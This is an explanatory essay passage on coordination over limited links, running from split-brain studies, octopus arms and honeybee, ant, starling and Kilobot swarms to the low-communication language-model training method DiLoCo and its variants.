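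A single crossing of the callosum does little harm, but in some calculations, groups of cells may have to adjust to each other repeatedly before they settle on an answer. Ten round trips would take half a second, during which a ball thrown at 20 metres a second travels 10 metres. If the fibres are 12.5 centimetres long, that delay implies a signal speed of 5 metres a second. At that speed, cells two centimetres apart could complete ten round trips in 80 milliseconds.

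Ringo and colleagues conjectured that brains avoid the delay by gathering everything needed for a fast, detailed task on one side. Tasks that share some cells would then end up on the same side, and the hemispheres would specialise, as the left does in speech for most people. Larger brains have longer delays, so elephants and whales should have especially specialised hemispheres.

The speed of an insulated fibre rises roughly in proportion to its diameter, but its cross-sectional area rises with the square of the diameter. In a bundle of fixed size, halving the delay therefore leaves room for only a quarter as many fibres. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports that most callosal fibres are about as thin in large mammals as in small ones, and that large brains add a small number of thick, fast ones.

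The fast channels seem to be enough for simple signals. *The optic chiasm* describes a 1912 test in which people see a flash on one side and respond with the hand on the same side or the opposite one. When they use the opposite hand, the signal has to cross between the hemispheres, which adds only a few milliseconds in healthy people, far less than 25.

The evidence for the conjecture itself is mixed. Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues (2023), in *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals*, compared hand and paw preferences in 28 species. If the conjecture is right, species with larger brains should have fewer individuals without a preference, but the researchers found no such relation. Species with larger brains had more right-handed animals and fewer left-handed ones. Only two of the six preregistered predictions held up. The researchers suggest that social animals may benefit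 from all favouring the same side. Limb preference is a rough test of the conjecture, which is about fast and detailed tasks, and the sample included no elephants or whales.

Ringo and colleagues also simulated pairs of linked networks, and found that pairs with a longer delay depended less on the link when they had little time to answer. *Uniquely human developmental timing may drive cerebral lateralization and interhemispheric coupling* (Cipollini and Cottrell, 2013) reanalysed the results. The delays were one step and ten steps, and the curves for the two delays coincided when one was shifted by nine steps. The longer delay had made cooperation start later but had not reduced it. The simulated halves also shared their output cells, which gave them a second link that the delay did not affect.

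Cipollini and Cottrell think that unreliable timing in childhood matters more than long delays. Many of a newborn's callosal fibres are very thin and uninsulated, and their delays vary. In their simulation, networks with a noisy link came to rely on it less. This fits the finding that a known delay is easier to coordinate across than a variable one, although they added noise to the signals' strength, not their timing.

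### What patients say after surgeons cut the link

Surgeons sometimes cut the whole corpus callosum to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. In some patients they have also cut smaller bundles between the hemispheres, but connections through deeper parts of the brain remain. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began a series of experiments with these split-brain patients.

What a person sees to the left of their point of gaze goes first to the right hemisphere, and what they see to the right goes first to the left hemisphere. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left can speak. The experimenters flashed a picture on one side, too briefly for the eyes to turn towards it, or placed an object in one hand out of sight. Patients could name a picture or object on the right. When it was on the left, they often said nothing was there,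 yet they could pick out the matching object with their left hand.

de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, a review by researchers from both sides of the later dispute, describe a patient called Joe. When the word "Texas" appeared on his left, his left hand drew a cowboy hat, and he could not say why.

Other patients did give reasons. In an experiment by Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux, a patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken's claw and his right saw a snowy scene. His right hand then chose a chicken from a set of pictures, and his left hand chose a shovel. He explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled speech, had not seen the snow, so it produced a reason from what it had seen. Gazzaniga called the system that produces such explanations the interpreter.

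*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient, TJ, who tried to copy patterns with coloured blocks. With her right hand she could not even arrange four blocks in a square, and she said that something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then quickly copied five of six patterns. Her explanation was sincere and fitted all the information available to her left hemisphere, which shows the risk of relying on one part of a system to report on the whole.

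Together, the hemispheres can also hold knowledge that neither has alone. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) describes a patient who saw "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other. His left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a sausage in a bun. Like the two stations that each knew of one blocked road, his hemispheres had only distributed knowledge of the hot dog. Both contributed to the drawing, so it contained both facts, but neither hemisphere had combined them.

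Separation has some advantages. In a 1994 experiment that Volz and colleagues cite, split-brain patients found a target among other shapes about twice as fast when half the shapes were on each side as when all were on one side. People with an intact corpus callosum were no faster when the shapes were divided.

Outside the laboratory, the patients seem ordinary and report feeling unchanged. One likely reason is that they can move their eyes, so both hemispheres soon see the whole scene. Each hemisphere learns about the other's side by seeing it directly, as B's staff may learn that the bridge is burning by seeing the smoke.

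### One perceiver or two

The classic result suggests two perceivers, one of which can't speak. Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) challenged this in *Split brain* by extensively testing two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. As in earlier studies, the patients could not compare things on the left with things on the right. But they knew when something had appeared anywhere in view, and could report its location, orientation and identity far more accurately than chance. They did so equally well with either hand or in words, even when they were confident of their answers. The researchers concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver.

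According to de Haan and colleagues, performance in that study depended on where a picture appeared and hardly at all on how the patient answered. One patient was better at matching pictures shown on the left and at choosing verbal labels for those shown on the right, whether he answered with his left hand, his right hand or by speaking. This is hard to explain if each hemisphere controls only its own hand.

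Volz and colleagues offer three other explanations. Either hemisphere can guide either arm in simple pointing, so the hemisphere that saw a spot may have pointed to it with the hand that the other hemisphere mainly controls. Deeper connections between the hemispheres can carry rough information about location. One hemisphere may also cue the other through tiny movements of the eyes or face, which researchers call cross-cueing.

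A patient known as LB could name digits from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but took longer the larger the digit was. He said that he counted silently until one number stood out. With eight possible digits, his left hemisphere needed three bits of information, and a single well-timed signal supplied them because both hemispheres knew the list and could follow the count. Nobody knows whether that signal travelled through his muscles or inside his brain. The method would fail for an arbitrary picture, because the hemispheres would have no shared list of possibilities to count through.

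Pinto and his colleagues replied that cross-cueing should take time, yet the patient's hands responded about as fast on either side. Volz and colleagues answered that the hints might be very fast after many years of practice, and that the 2017 study gave no response times for the spoken answers. In an older experiment, choosing aloud between two numbers took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer when the numbers appeared on the left. Volz and colleagues also say that the patient could locate things across the divide but not identify them, whereas according to the 2017 study's summary, the patient could do both.

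In the review by de Haan and colleagues, both camps agreed that probably all patients can detect and locate things on both sides. Many can tell whether two separated lines would meet if extended, or whether two flashes look like one moving dot, even across the midline. Most can't compare shapes or objects. The deeper links therefore seem to carry information about position and movement much better than details of what an object is. Both camps also agreed that the evidence could not yet settle whether the patients had one consciousness or two, although Pinto, Villa and colleagues again argued for one in *Visual integration across fixation* (2023).

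Delay alone can't explain the division. *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy*, which pooled 50 years of data, found that a crossed response to a flash takes about 36 to 61 milliseconds longer than an uncrossed one after a complete cut. That is more than in healthy people but not much more than the one-way delay that Ringo and colleagues estimated for an ordinary fibre. Patients can still send a simple signal across quickly, but they mostly lose the capacity to send detail, so these experiments are better evidence about narrow links than about slow ones.

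### One centimetre of fibres

A patient known as BT kept about a centimetre of fibres at the back of his corpus callosum. According to Fernandez (2025) in *New findings in split-brain science*, his surgeon had meant to cut all of it but stopped because an artery was becoming dangerously congested. The remaining fibres mainly serve vision, so Bekir and colleagues expected BT to combine what he saw on both sides but not what he felt with each hand.

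They tested him about six years after the operation and compared him with three patients whose corpus callosum was completely cut. In one test, the experimenter touched a finger on one hand, and the patient indicated the same spot on that hand or the matching spot on the other. In another, the patient felt an object with the left hand and named it.

| Patient | Callosum | Touch located on the same hand | Touch located on the other hand | Objects named from the left hand |
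|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| NR | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 1 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

BT showed no sign of disconnection in any test. The touch results are strong, especially the contrast between BT and TJ. The naming results are weaker, because BT named only one more object than NR, whom the researchers counted as failing. NR also copied block patterns with both hands, perhaps because he had practised similar tasks.

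Bekir and colleagues think their results support the classic view over Pinto's. The results do show that some patients have a severe disconnection. But the researchers did not test whether the patients could locate something they saw, which almost all split-brain patients can do. Performance on touch tasks also varies between patients. De Haan and colleagues cite a study in which patients compared objects in their two hands with about 80 per cent accuracy.

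Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, measured brain activity in a larger group that included BT. Petrova (2025) describes the study in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*. Four of the six patients had a complete cut, one kept about 62 per cent of the callosum, and BT kept about 10 per cent. The researchers scanned the patients at rest, looked for regions whose activity rose and fell together, and compared the results with scans of 100 healthy adults. After a complete cut, activity in the two hemispheres was largely uncorrelated. In both patients with a partial cut, the pattern was close to normal across the whole brain, far beyond the regions that the remaining fibres would normally connect.

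Signals may have found new routes through the remaining fibres. Fernandez reports that the team saw some unusual front-to-back routing in the brain. Earlier patients with a similar remnant still had some deficits two to six months after surgery, which suggests that recovery takes time. But nobody tested BT until almost six years after his operation, so he may never have had a deficit. The size of the remnant may also matter, if integration fails only when the remnant is smaller than some threshold.

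BT's case shows that a brain can do without most of its main link, but it doesn't show that a very narrow link is enough for unity. Ten per cent of 200 million fibres is still about 20 million. Even if each carried only one bit a second, together they would carry 20,000 times as much as the stations' radio. Activity that rises and falls together in the two hemispheres also doesn't show what information they exchange.

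### Arms with most of the neurons

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two thirds of them in its arms, or some 40 million in each. The nerves joining the arms to the brain contain far fewer fibres than the arms have neurons, so the brain can't receive everything the arms sense or control every muscle in detail.

In 2001, German Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between an octopus's arm and its brain, then stimulated the arm's nerve cord. The arm extended almost exactly as it does in an intact animal, with a bend travelling from the base towards the tip. The brain apparently needs only to start the movement and set its direction, while circuits in the arm handle the rest, so little information has to cross the narrow link between them.

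A severed arm can also grasp things and pull away from a harmful stimulus. Nir Nesher and colleagues found in 2014 that its suckers grip most surfaces, including a skinned octopus arm, but not octopus skin, so something in the skin evidently blocks the grip. A local rule like this keeps the eight arms from seizing each other without the brain having to track each arm's position. It works like the agreement that A's crews stay west of the stream and B's stay east.

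The brain can override the rule, since intact octopuses sometimes picked up severed arms by the skin. The brain can also guide an arm by sight. In a 2011 experiment by Tamar Gutnick and colleagues, octopuses learned to push one arm through a clear maze to food they could see. Part of the route was out of the water, so the arm could not find the food by taste.

A severed octopus arm has reflexes and skilled movements, but nobody has shown that it pursues goals of its own, so this evidence doesn't support the claim in some popular accounts that the octopus has nine brains. The octopus is a good example of the mixed rule from the firebreak problem, in which a common plan leaves the details to whoever has fresh information. But its arms can't defect, because they share a stomach and depend on the same animal's survival.

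### Whether a mind can be too large

If slow signals push work to one side of a brain, they might split a much larger mind into separate minds. Anders Sandberg's 1999 essay *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, about planet-sized computers, treats communication delay as one of the basic limits on their design. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark estimates that a mind as large as the galaxy could have only about one global thought every 100,000 years.

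The figures in the table are based on two assumptions. A decision involving the whole mind takes 20 crossings, which is half a second in a human brain, and signals in the larger minds travel at the speed of light.

| Mind | One crossing | A decision that takes 20 crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 25 milliseconds | 0.5 seconds |
| As wide as the Earth | 42 milliseconds | 0.85 seconds |
| As wide as the Earth's orbit | 17 minutes | 5.5 hours |
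| As wide as the galaxy | 100,000 years | 2 million years |

Nerve signals are so slow that light could travel 7,500 kilometres in the time they take to cross a human brain. So delay alone doesn't prevent a mind far larger than ours from making joint decisions at a human pace.

These figures set a maximum size only if we assume that a mind stops being a single mind when its thoughts take too long. Suppose every cell and signal in a brain slowed down a thousandfold. The same events would occur in the same order, from the same causes, and each hemisphere would receive the other's signals at the same point in its own work. Someone who could observe only these events, without an outside clock, could not tell the slow brain from the original. If the original was a single mind, it is hard to see why the slow one wouldn't be.

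A mind's unity therefore depends on how long signals take relative to the speed of its parts. By that standard, the human brain is well connected. A cell that fires 100 times a second fires only two or three times in the 25 milliseconds a signal takes to cross between the hemispheres. In an Earth-sized computer whose parts take a nanosecond for each step, each part would complete about 42 million steps while a signal crossed the machine. The unity of the human mind is poor evidence that such a computer would be equally unified.

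The parts of the large computer would face the same choice as the stations, between waiting for messages and acting alone. Waiting would waste most of their fast hardware. If they acted alone, they could merge their evidence later. But if the parts of a galaxy-sized mind also revised their goals during 100,000 years without an answer, they might have little in common except their origin.

The speed of outside events sets a separate limit. The brain that runs a thousand times slower would need more than eight minutes to make a decision that takes an ordinary brain half a second, so it could never catch a ball, however unified it was. A large mind in a fast world has to leave urgent responses to small parts. Tegmark expects large minds to delegate in this way and compares it with the blink reflex. Similarly, a circuit in the human spinal cord pulls a hand away from a hot stove before the brain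 can respond, and we still regard someone with such reflexes as one person.

So the argument from signal speed shows that a mind can't be large, decide quickly and consult all its parts on every decision at the same time, but it doesn't establish a maximum size for a mind. If a competitor exploited a large mind's slowness, the large mind might have to delegate decisions or might lose, but it wouldn't have to become many minds.

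### Sharing information and sharing an experience

All this concerns whether parts share information and act together, which is a separate question from whether they share one consciousness. De Haan and colleagues define a unified consciousness as one in which all the experiences in a system belong to a single subject. The two stations could keep identical maps without sharing any experience.

Theories of consciousness disagree about whether a single subject requires integrated information. Integrated information theory holds that a conscious subject exists where information is most integrated. After a complete cut of the corpus callosum, far more information passes within each hemisphere than between them, so the theory implies two subjects. Recurrent processing theory holds that one mind can experience information it has not integrated, which allows for one subject even after the cut.

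Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that no way of counting minds fits the split-brain patients. The right hemisphere understands too much to be an unconscious machine. If the patients have two minds, their ordinary behaviour is puzzling, and if they have one, the experimental results are puzzling. Saying that a second mind appears only in the laboratory would be arbitrary, since the brain's structure does not change there. Nagel concluded that the patients have no whole number of minds. This is better understood as a doubt about counting minds at all, which he thought might extend to people with intact brains, although De Haan and colleagues take it to suggest something like one and a half minds.

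Philosophers disagree about how to count the minds of split-brain patients. Tim Bayne suggests that a single consciousness switches between the hemispheres. That would explain why patients rarely seem to be in conflict, but it fits less well with their ability to search both sides of the visual field at once. Michael Lockwood argued that consciousness can be partly unified, so that two streams share some experiences and not others. Many philosophers find this hard to imagine, though that may only reflect the limits of imagination. Elizabeth Schechter holds that the patients have two minds but are still one person, partly because the two minds share a body and a life.

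De Haan and colleagues propose an experiment in which a patient would choose one of four options and signal the choice by imagining a particular activity, while a scanner read each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres chose independently, they would agree only about a quarter of the time, which would be strong evidence against a single mind. Constant agreement would be harder to interpret, because two minds with the same memories and habits might well make the same choice.

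## What swarms show about acting together without a shared map

Millions of fibres join the hemispheres of a brain, while a bee has contact with only a few others at a time. Yet a swarm of several thousand bees can choose one new home from many and fly there together. Biologists' observations of nest choice suggest that the bees follow rules that turn their separate local views into a good decision without building a common picture of the options.

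### How honeybees choose a nest

When a colony divides in spring, the queen leaves with thousands of workers, and they cluster near the old hive for a few days. Several hundred of the oldest bees act as scouts. A scout that finds a suitable hollow returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance that shows other bees the site's direction and distance. The better the site seems to her, the more intensely she dances, so better sites attract more scouts. According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*, most bees never visit any site, and most of those that do visit only one. Few bees can therefore compare two sites directly.

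A scout also eventually loses interest in a site, even an excellent one. A site keeps its support only if its dancers recruit new scouts as fast as the old ones give up.

Scouts can also stop one another's dances. A scout butts her head against a dancer and gives a short vibration called a stop signal. A single signal rarely ends a dance, but *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* notes that the effects add up.

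The scouts make the decision at the nest site. When enough of them are there at once to form a quorum, they return to the cluster and make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up for flight. Unlike the majority in the five-station vote, this quorum depends on the number of bees at one site, so two sites could in principle reach it at the same time, and the swarm might then break up in the air.

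Biologists studied the stop signal on an island with no natural nest holes. They gave each of two swarms a choice of two identical boxes, and marked scouts with pink paint at one box and yellow at the other. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts marked at the other box and only 24 from scouts marked at their own. After the piping began, they received 185 from the other box's scouts and 210 from their own, so scouts were now stopping dances for both boxes. When two other swarms had only one box, 26 per cent of dancers received stop signals during the choice, compared with 66 per cent when there were two.

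The same researchers recorded 525 stop signals during 109 dances in other swarms. Most came near the end of a dance, even in long dances, which suggests the signals made the dancers stop. But the researchers only watched the bees, and an experiment that added or blocked signals would give stronger evidence.

### Why stop signals break a tie

*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* gives a standard model of the process. If xᵢ is the share of scouts committed to site i and u is the share committed to none, then xᵢ changes at the rate

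γᵢu − αᵢxᵢ + ρᵢuxᵢ − Σ βⱼᵢxⱼxᵢ.

The terms stand for scouts discovering the site, giving up on it, joining because of a dance, and abandoning it because of stop signals from supporters of other sites j.

If two sites are equally good, subtracting one site's equation from the other's shows that any lead grows at the rate ρu − α, so it grows only when the uncommitted share of scouts, u, is above α/ρ. With made-up hourly rates of 0.1 for γ, 0.2 for α and 1 for ρ, that threshold is 20 per cent. Without stop signals, each site ends up with 42 per cent of the scouts and only 16 per cent are uncommitted, so any lead shrinks and the swarm stays deadlocked. With stop signals at a rate β of 1, an even split leaves 38 per cent uncommitted, and a small chance lead grows until one site has 77 per cent of the scouts and the other has 3 per cent. In this example, any β above 0.125 breaks the deadlock.

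When the swarm takes off, no bee knows how many sites the scouts found or how the sites compared. A scout from the winning site knows that it is good and that many other scouts went there, while a scout from a losing site may know only that she stopped dancing for it. The facts about all the sites were distributed knowledge, and the swarm used them without any bee putting them together.

The bees do share a code, since they all read the dance the same way, as directions relative to the sun. In terms of the two stations, they share a map's grid but not what is drawn on it.

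### Marks that others find later

Crews searching a village could paint a mark on the door of every empty house. Another crew that arrives later can read the mark, even if the two crews can't contact each other. Biologists call coordination through such traces stigmergy. The environment stores the information, so the parts of the system don't need a communication link or have to be there at the same time. However, a crew can read the mark only at the door, and the mark can be wrong if someone has since gone back inside.

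Ants leave trails of scent, called pheromones, to food. The trails evaporate, which removes old information without any ant having to know it is old. If a trail loses half its strength every 30 minutes and attracts ants until it is down to a sixteenth, it will keep drawing ants for two hours after the food runs out. If food sources last only 20 minutes, most trails will lead to food that is gone. But if the half-life is one minute, a trail stops attracting ants after four, and ants on a ten-minute journey will never find it on their way back.

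Marks therefore have to last longer than the time between visits, but not much longer than the facts they record stay true. If those facts change more often than visitors pass, no rate of fading works.

Fresh marks can also preserve an outdated choice. In 1989, Simon Goss and colleagues reported that Argentine ants with an established trail along a long path mostly kept to it when a shorter one was added. Ants that followed the trail strengthened it. Some imprecision helps because ants that stray from a trail may find something better. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Improves Multi-agent Social Learning* (Liu, Lawry and Crosscombe, 2026) cites research suggesting that variation in how closely ants follow trails helps them respond to change.

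### How a turn crosses a flock

Starlings in a flock coordinate much faster, although each responds directly only to birds nearby. Cavagna, Cimarelli and colleagues reconstructed the positions and velocities of individual birds in large flocks (*Scale-free correlations in bird flocks*, 2009). They compared each bird's velocity with the flock's average and checked whether birds far apart deviated from it in similar ways. The distance over which these deviations were correlated grew with the size of the flock, and was about twice as long in a flock twice as wide.

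Cavagna and colleagues suggested that flocks are close to a critical point, a state in which a small disturbance can affect the whole system. *Colloquium* (2017), a review of criticality in living systems, points out that correlations in direction may have a simpler cause. A flock has no built-in preferred heading, so small changes in heading can spread easily. That explanation doesn't cover why speeds are also correlated. But *Marginal speed confinement resolves the conflict between correlation and control* (2021) argues that flocks are too orderly for the standard critical-point explanation.

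A turn in a starling flock starts in one place and passes from bird to bird. *Superfluid transport of information in turning flocks of starlings* (2013) measured speeds of 10 to 20 metres per second, with hardly any weakening along the way. At those speeds, a turn crosses a flock 30 metres wide in 1.5 to 3 seconds. It takes twice as long to cross a flock twice as wide, whereas a signal that spread by diffusion would take four times as long.

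Alessandro Attanasi and colleagues explained this by giving turning birds a kind of inertia. *Information transfer enhanced by non-reciprocity in a model of turning flocks* (2026) builds on this idea. However, *Collective Turns in Spinless Flocks* (2025) presents a model without this inertia in which turns also spread at a constant speed, so the measured speed alone can't show which explanation is right.

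A turn passes through a starling flock as little more than a new heading, so a bird on the far side can't tell whether the first bird saw a falcon or merely drifted. *Emergence of collective changes in travel direction of starling flocks* (2014) traces collective turns to fluctuations in individual birds' flight, so the flock may turn together for no good reason.

### Robots that adapted better with less communication

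If a few members of a swarm discover that the world has changed, they have to win over a majority that still holds the old opinion. In *When less is more*, Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021) tested how communication range affects this, using 50 Kilobots, small robots that move at about a centimetre a second, in an arena one metre square. The robots had to agree on the best of three sites.

Each robot remembered one preferred site and estimated its quality, with some error, when it came within 20 centimetres. Twice a second it could broadcast the site's location, with a probability equal to its quality estimate. These broadcasts acted as votes, so better sites got more of them, just as bees dance more for better sites. Every two seconds, a robot read one of the messages it had received from its neighbours. If the message named a different site, the robot stopped voting, travelled towards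 that site and estimated its quality before voting again. The robots never passed on their estimates, so one robot's error could not spread directly. A robot could also switch to a better site it found by itself.

All the robots initially favoured a site with a quality of 0.6, and then a site with a quality of 0.8 appeared. A swarm passed the test if, on average, more than 80 per cent of its robots favoured the better site during the last ten minutes. All six swarms of real robots passed with a communication range of 10 centimetres, but swarms did not adapt reliably when every robot could communicate with every other. In simulations with sites of quality 0.7 and 0.8, fully connected swarms of more than ten robots never adapted. A very short range slowed adaptation, so an intermediate range worked best.

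The explanation is that votes compete for attention. In a crowd, a robot that has just found the better site is one voice among 50, while it constantly hears votes for the old site. In the simplest version of the researchers' model, robots switch directly to a rival site. From its equations, the number of robots that the new site gains by persuasion for each one it loses is

(q/r) × (1 + Kx)/(1 + Ky),

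where q and r are the qualities of the new and old sites, x and y are the shares of robots that back them, and K measures how many others a robot meets in a given time. K rises with the communication range and with crowding. The table uses qualities of 0.8 and 0.6.

| K | 1 robot in 50 backs the new site | 1 in 5 | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
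| 50 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 1.33 |

A figure below one means that the new site loses supporters through communication. Robots that keep finding the site by themselves can make up for a small loss, but not for a loss of 20 to 1. Once the groups are equal, the better site has the advantage at any range.

### How far the result extends

In Talamali and colleagues' simulations, news usually died out in fully connected swarms, but when it did spread, it spread fastest there. The University of Sheffield's *Less chat can help robots make better decisions* is therefore too broad in saying that the study disproved the theory that more connections always make information exchange more effective. Robots with perfect sensors did best with no communication. The researchers expect less communication to help in any voting system where each extra supporter among a robot's neighbours adds less than the last to an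 opinion's chance of being adopted. The effect also appeared when each robot followed the majority of its neighbours, and some of the same researchers later found it in a task where robots judged a changing environment.

The physical experiment also relied on a central system. Overhead cameras tracked the robots, and a computer sent them their positions and simulated both the sites and the long-range messages. The robots could use a location sent by another robot only because they shared a coordinate system.

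More communication can help when robots share observations instead of opinions. In *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments*, Siemensma, Travassos and colleagues (2026) simulated robots that had to decide whether a floor had more black or white tiles. The majority colour changed halfway through each 20-minute run. The robots pooled their samples, and each discarded its old evidence when recent samples differed too much from what it expected. This method gave better beliefs than two earlier ones when the change was large, but when the change was small, the method did better only with more communication.

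That makes sense, because small changes take more evidence to detect. If 45 per cent of the tiles are white, a robot needs about 400 independent samples to be reasonably sure that white is in the minority. If 30 per cent are white, about 25 samples are enough. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of communication, because Siemensma and colleagues also changed the number of robots, using five that could all communicate with each other in one setting and eight with a short communication range in the other.

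Liu and colleagues studied a different remedy for groups that start out wrong. Each simulated agent keeps a list of situations it considers possible. When two agents meet, they keep only the situations on both lists if the lists' similarity exceeds a set threshold. Otherwise, they keep every situation on either list. Suppose A's staff think the fire is in valley 1, 2 or 3, and B's staff think it is in 2, 3 or 4. The lists share two of four valleys, a similarity of one half. If the threshold is below one half, both staffs narrow the search to valleys 2 and 3. If it is above one half, they consider all four.

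The more cautious rule improved accuracy in groups that started with a strong bias towards false beliefs, probably because uncertain agents in this model look for evidence. Stop signals have a similar effect because they free scouts from a choice they have already made. When agents communicated less often, their starting beliefs and the exact rule mattered less, which fits the Kilobot result.

### Choices that a swarm can't make this way

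A nest site is easy to vote on because one bee can judge it in one visit, and its quality doesn't depend on what the swarm does elsewhere. But whether a place is good for A's half of the firebreak depends on where B cuts the other half, so no scout can rate it alone. Scouts also can't easily combine facts into a new conclusion. If some found the village's western road blocked and others found the eastern one blocked, neither road would attract support, but no scout would report that the village was cut off.

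Natural selection has also had a very long time to adapt honeybees to choosing nests. A colony that chooses badly may not survive the winter, so bees have inherited both a sense of what makes a good site and suitable rates of dancing and giving up. Experiments show that similar rules can work in robots, and in simulations the rules coped with up to nine sites. But engineers supplied the measure of quality and had to choose the settings. Under one rule, robots reconsidered their choice with a fixed probability whenever they found another site. At 0.01 per cent the swarm rarely adapted, and at 40 per cent it could fail to settle when sites were similar. *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* finds, in a model of foraging bees, that the details of inhibition can also strongly affect how a colony responds to change.

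Worker bees in a swarm also have little to gain from misleading each other, because they all need the same nest. But the staff at A might keep voting for their own slope even if it needed little help. B's staff could check A's slope themselves, as the robots check sites, but that takes time and wouldn't stop A's staff from voting for it.

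## How well present AI systems keep a shared model

A swarm of bees can choose a nest even though no single bee has all the information. Data centres that train one language model together need closer agreement, because they have to finish with a single set of weights. Engineers have made this work over fairly slow links. Teams of AI agents that coordinate through messages and shared files have had more trouble staying in agreement, even on good links.

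### Training one network over slow links

A language model is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In each of many thousands of training steps, computers run a batch of text through the network, calculate how each weight should change to improve the network's predictions, and make the changes. Engineers usually divide the work by giving each group of processors a copy of the network and different text. The groups average their proposed changes at every step, so the copies stay identical.

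Sending changes to ten billion weights takes a lot of bandwidth. At 16 bits each, the changes come to 20 gigabytes, which takes 80 seconds to send at 2 gigabits per second. If the calculations for a step take 5 seconds, the processors spend 94 per cent of their time waiting.

*DiLoCo* (Distributed Low-Communication; Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) lets the copies diverge and reconciles them only occasionally. Each group of processors, or worker, starts from the same weights and trains alone for perhaps 500 steps. It then calculates how far each weight has moved since the last exchange, and the workers average these movements. If a weight started at 2.0, and one worker moved it to 2.4 and another to 2.2, the average movement is 0.3, so plain averaging would give both workers 2.3. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier exchanges, so a weight that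 keeps moving in one direction goes further. On the link in the example, the processors would wait only 3 per cent of the time if they exchanged every 500 steps.

In the main 2023 test, eight workers trained a network of 150 million weights, communicating only once every 500 steps. The network reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty about the next one, so lower is better. Communicating at every step gave a slightly worse 15.30. Each worker trained on a different kind of text, which did not hurt the result, since dividing the text at random gave 15.08. The largest network in the study had only 400 million weights.

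Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) reduced the bandwidth needed further in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*. Their workers exchange one part of the neural network at a time, keep training while the data travels, and send only four bits per weight. In a simulation, links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second were enough to keep the processors busy 95 per cent of the time for networks of 1 to 100 billion weights. Exchanging at every step required 100 to 300 gigabits per second to do the same. The larger networks didn't need faster links because each of their steps takes longer, which leaves more time for the exchange.

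These workers still had to wait for each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) compares this to the choice in the CAP theorem and describes a system that gives up consistency so that training can continue when hardware fails. A central synchroniser merges whichever copies are ready, even if there is only one. A failed worker has no influence until it returns, and its weights are then out of date. Messages carry a counter for each part, extending Lamport's single counter, to track which updates each part has received. Two sets of weights that have drifted apart can still be averaged, unlike two promises of the same tanker, so giving up consistency does little harm here.

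The team also tested how long the synchroniser should wait, using eight workers of unequal speed and a network of 2 billion weights.

| When the synchroniser merges | Time spent on useful work | Average score, text tests | Average score, image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| When all eight workers are ready | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| As soon as one is ready | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| After one is ready and a short extra wait | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

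Never waiting did real damage, especially on images. The short extra wait removed nearly all of that damage, and the workers lost no working time because they kept training during the wait.

The announcement *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the method trained a network of 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centres, it reduced the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. In actual training runs, average test accuracy was 64.1 per cent, compared with 64.4 for conventional training. The announcement also says that when hardware often fails, the new method spends 88 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 27 per cent for conventional training. The team's paper gives 58 per cent for conventional training that can continue with fewer chips, which is a fairer comparison.

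### What occasional exchange costs

Other studies find a larger drop in quality. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, compared DiLoCo, with an exchange every 30 steps, to conventional training. The table shows the difference in loss, a measure of prediction error. Negative figures mean DiLoCo had the lower error.

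| Weights | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty for dividing the work shrinks as networks grow, and with two workers it disappears. The single worker in the first column has no other worker to exchange with, so its advantage comes from the periodic momentum step, which evidently helps with or without a slow link. Compared with a single worker that also has this step, dividing the largest network's training among eight workers makes the result 1.5 per cent worse, and dividing it between two makes it 0.3 per cent worse. Dividing the work therefore always does some harm in this table, though the benefit of the momentum step sometimes hides it.

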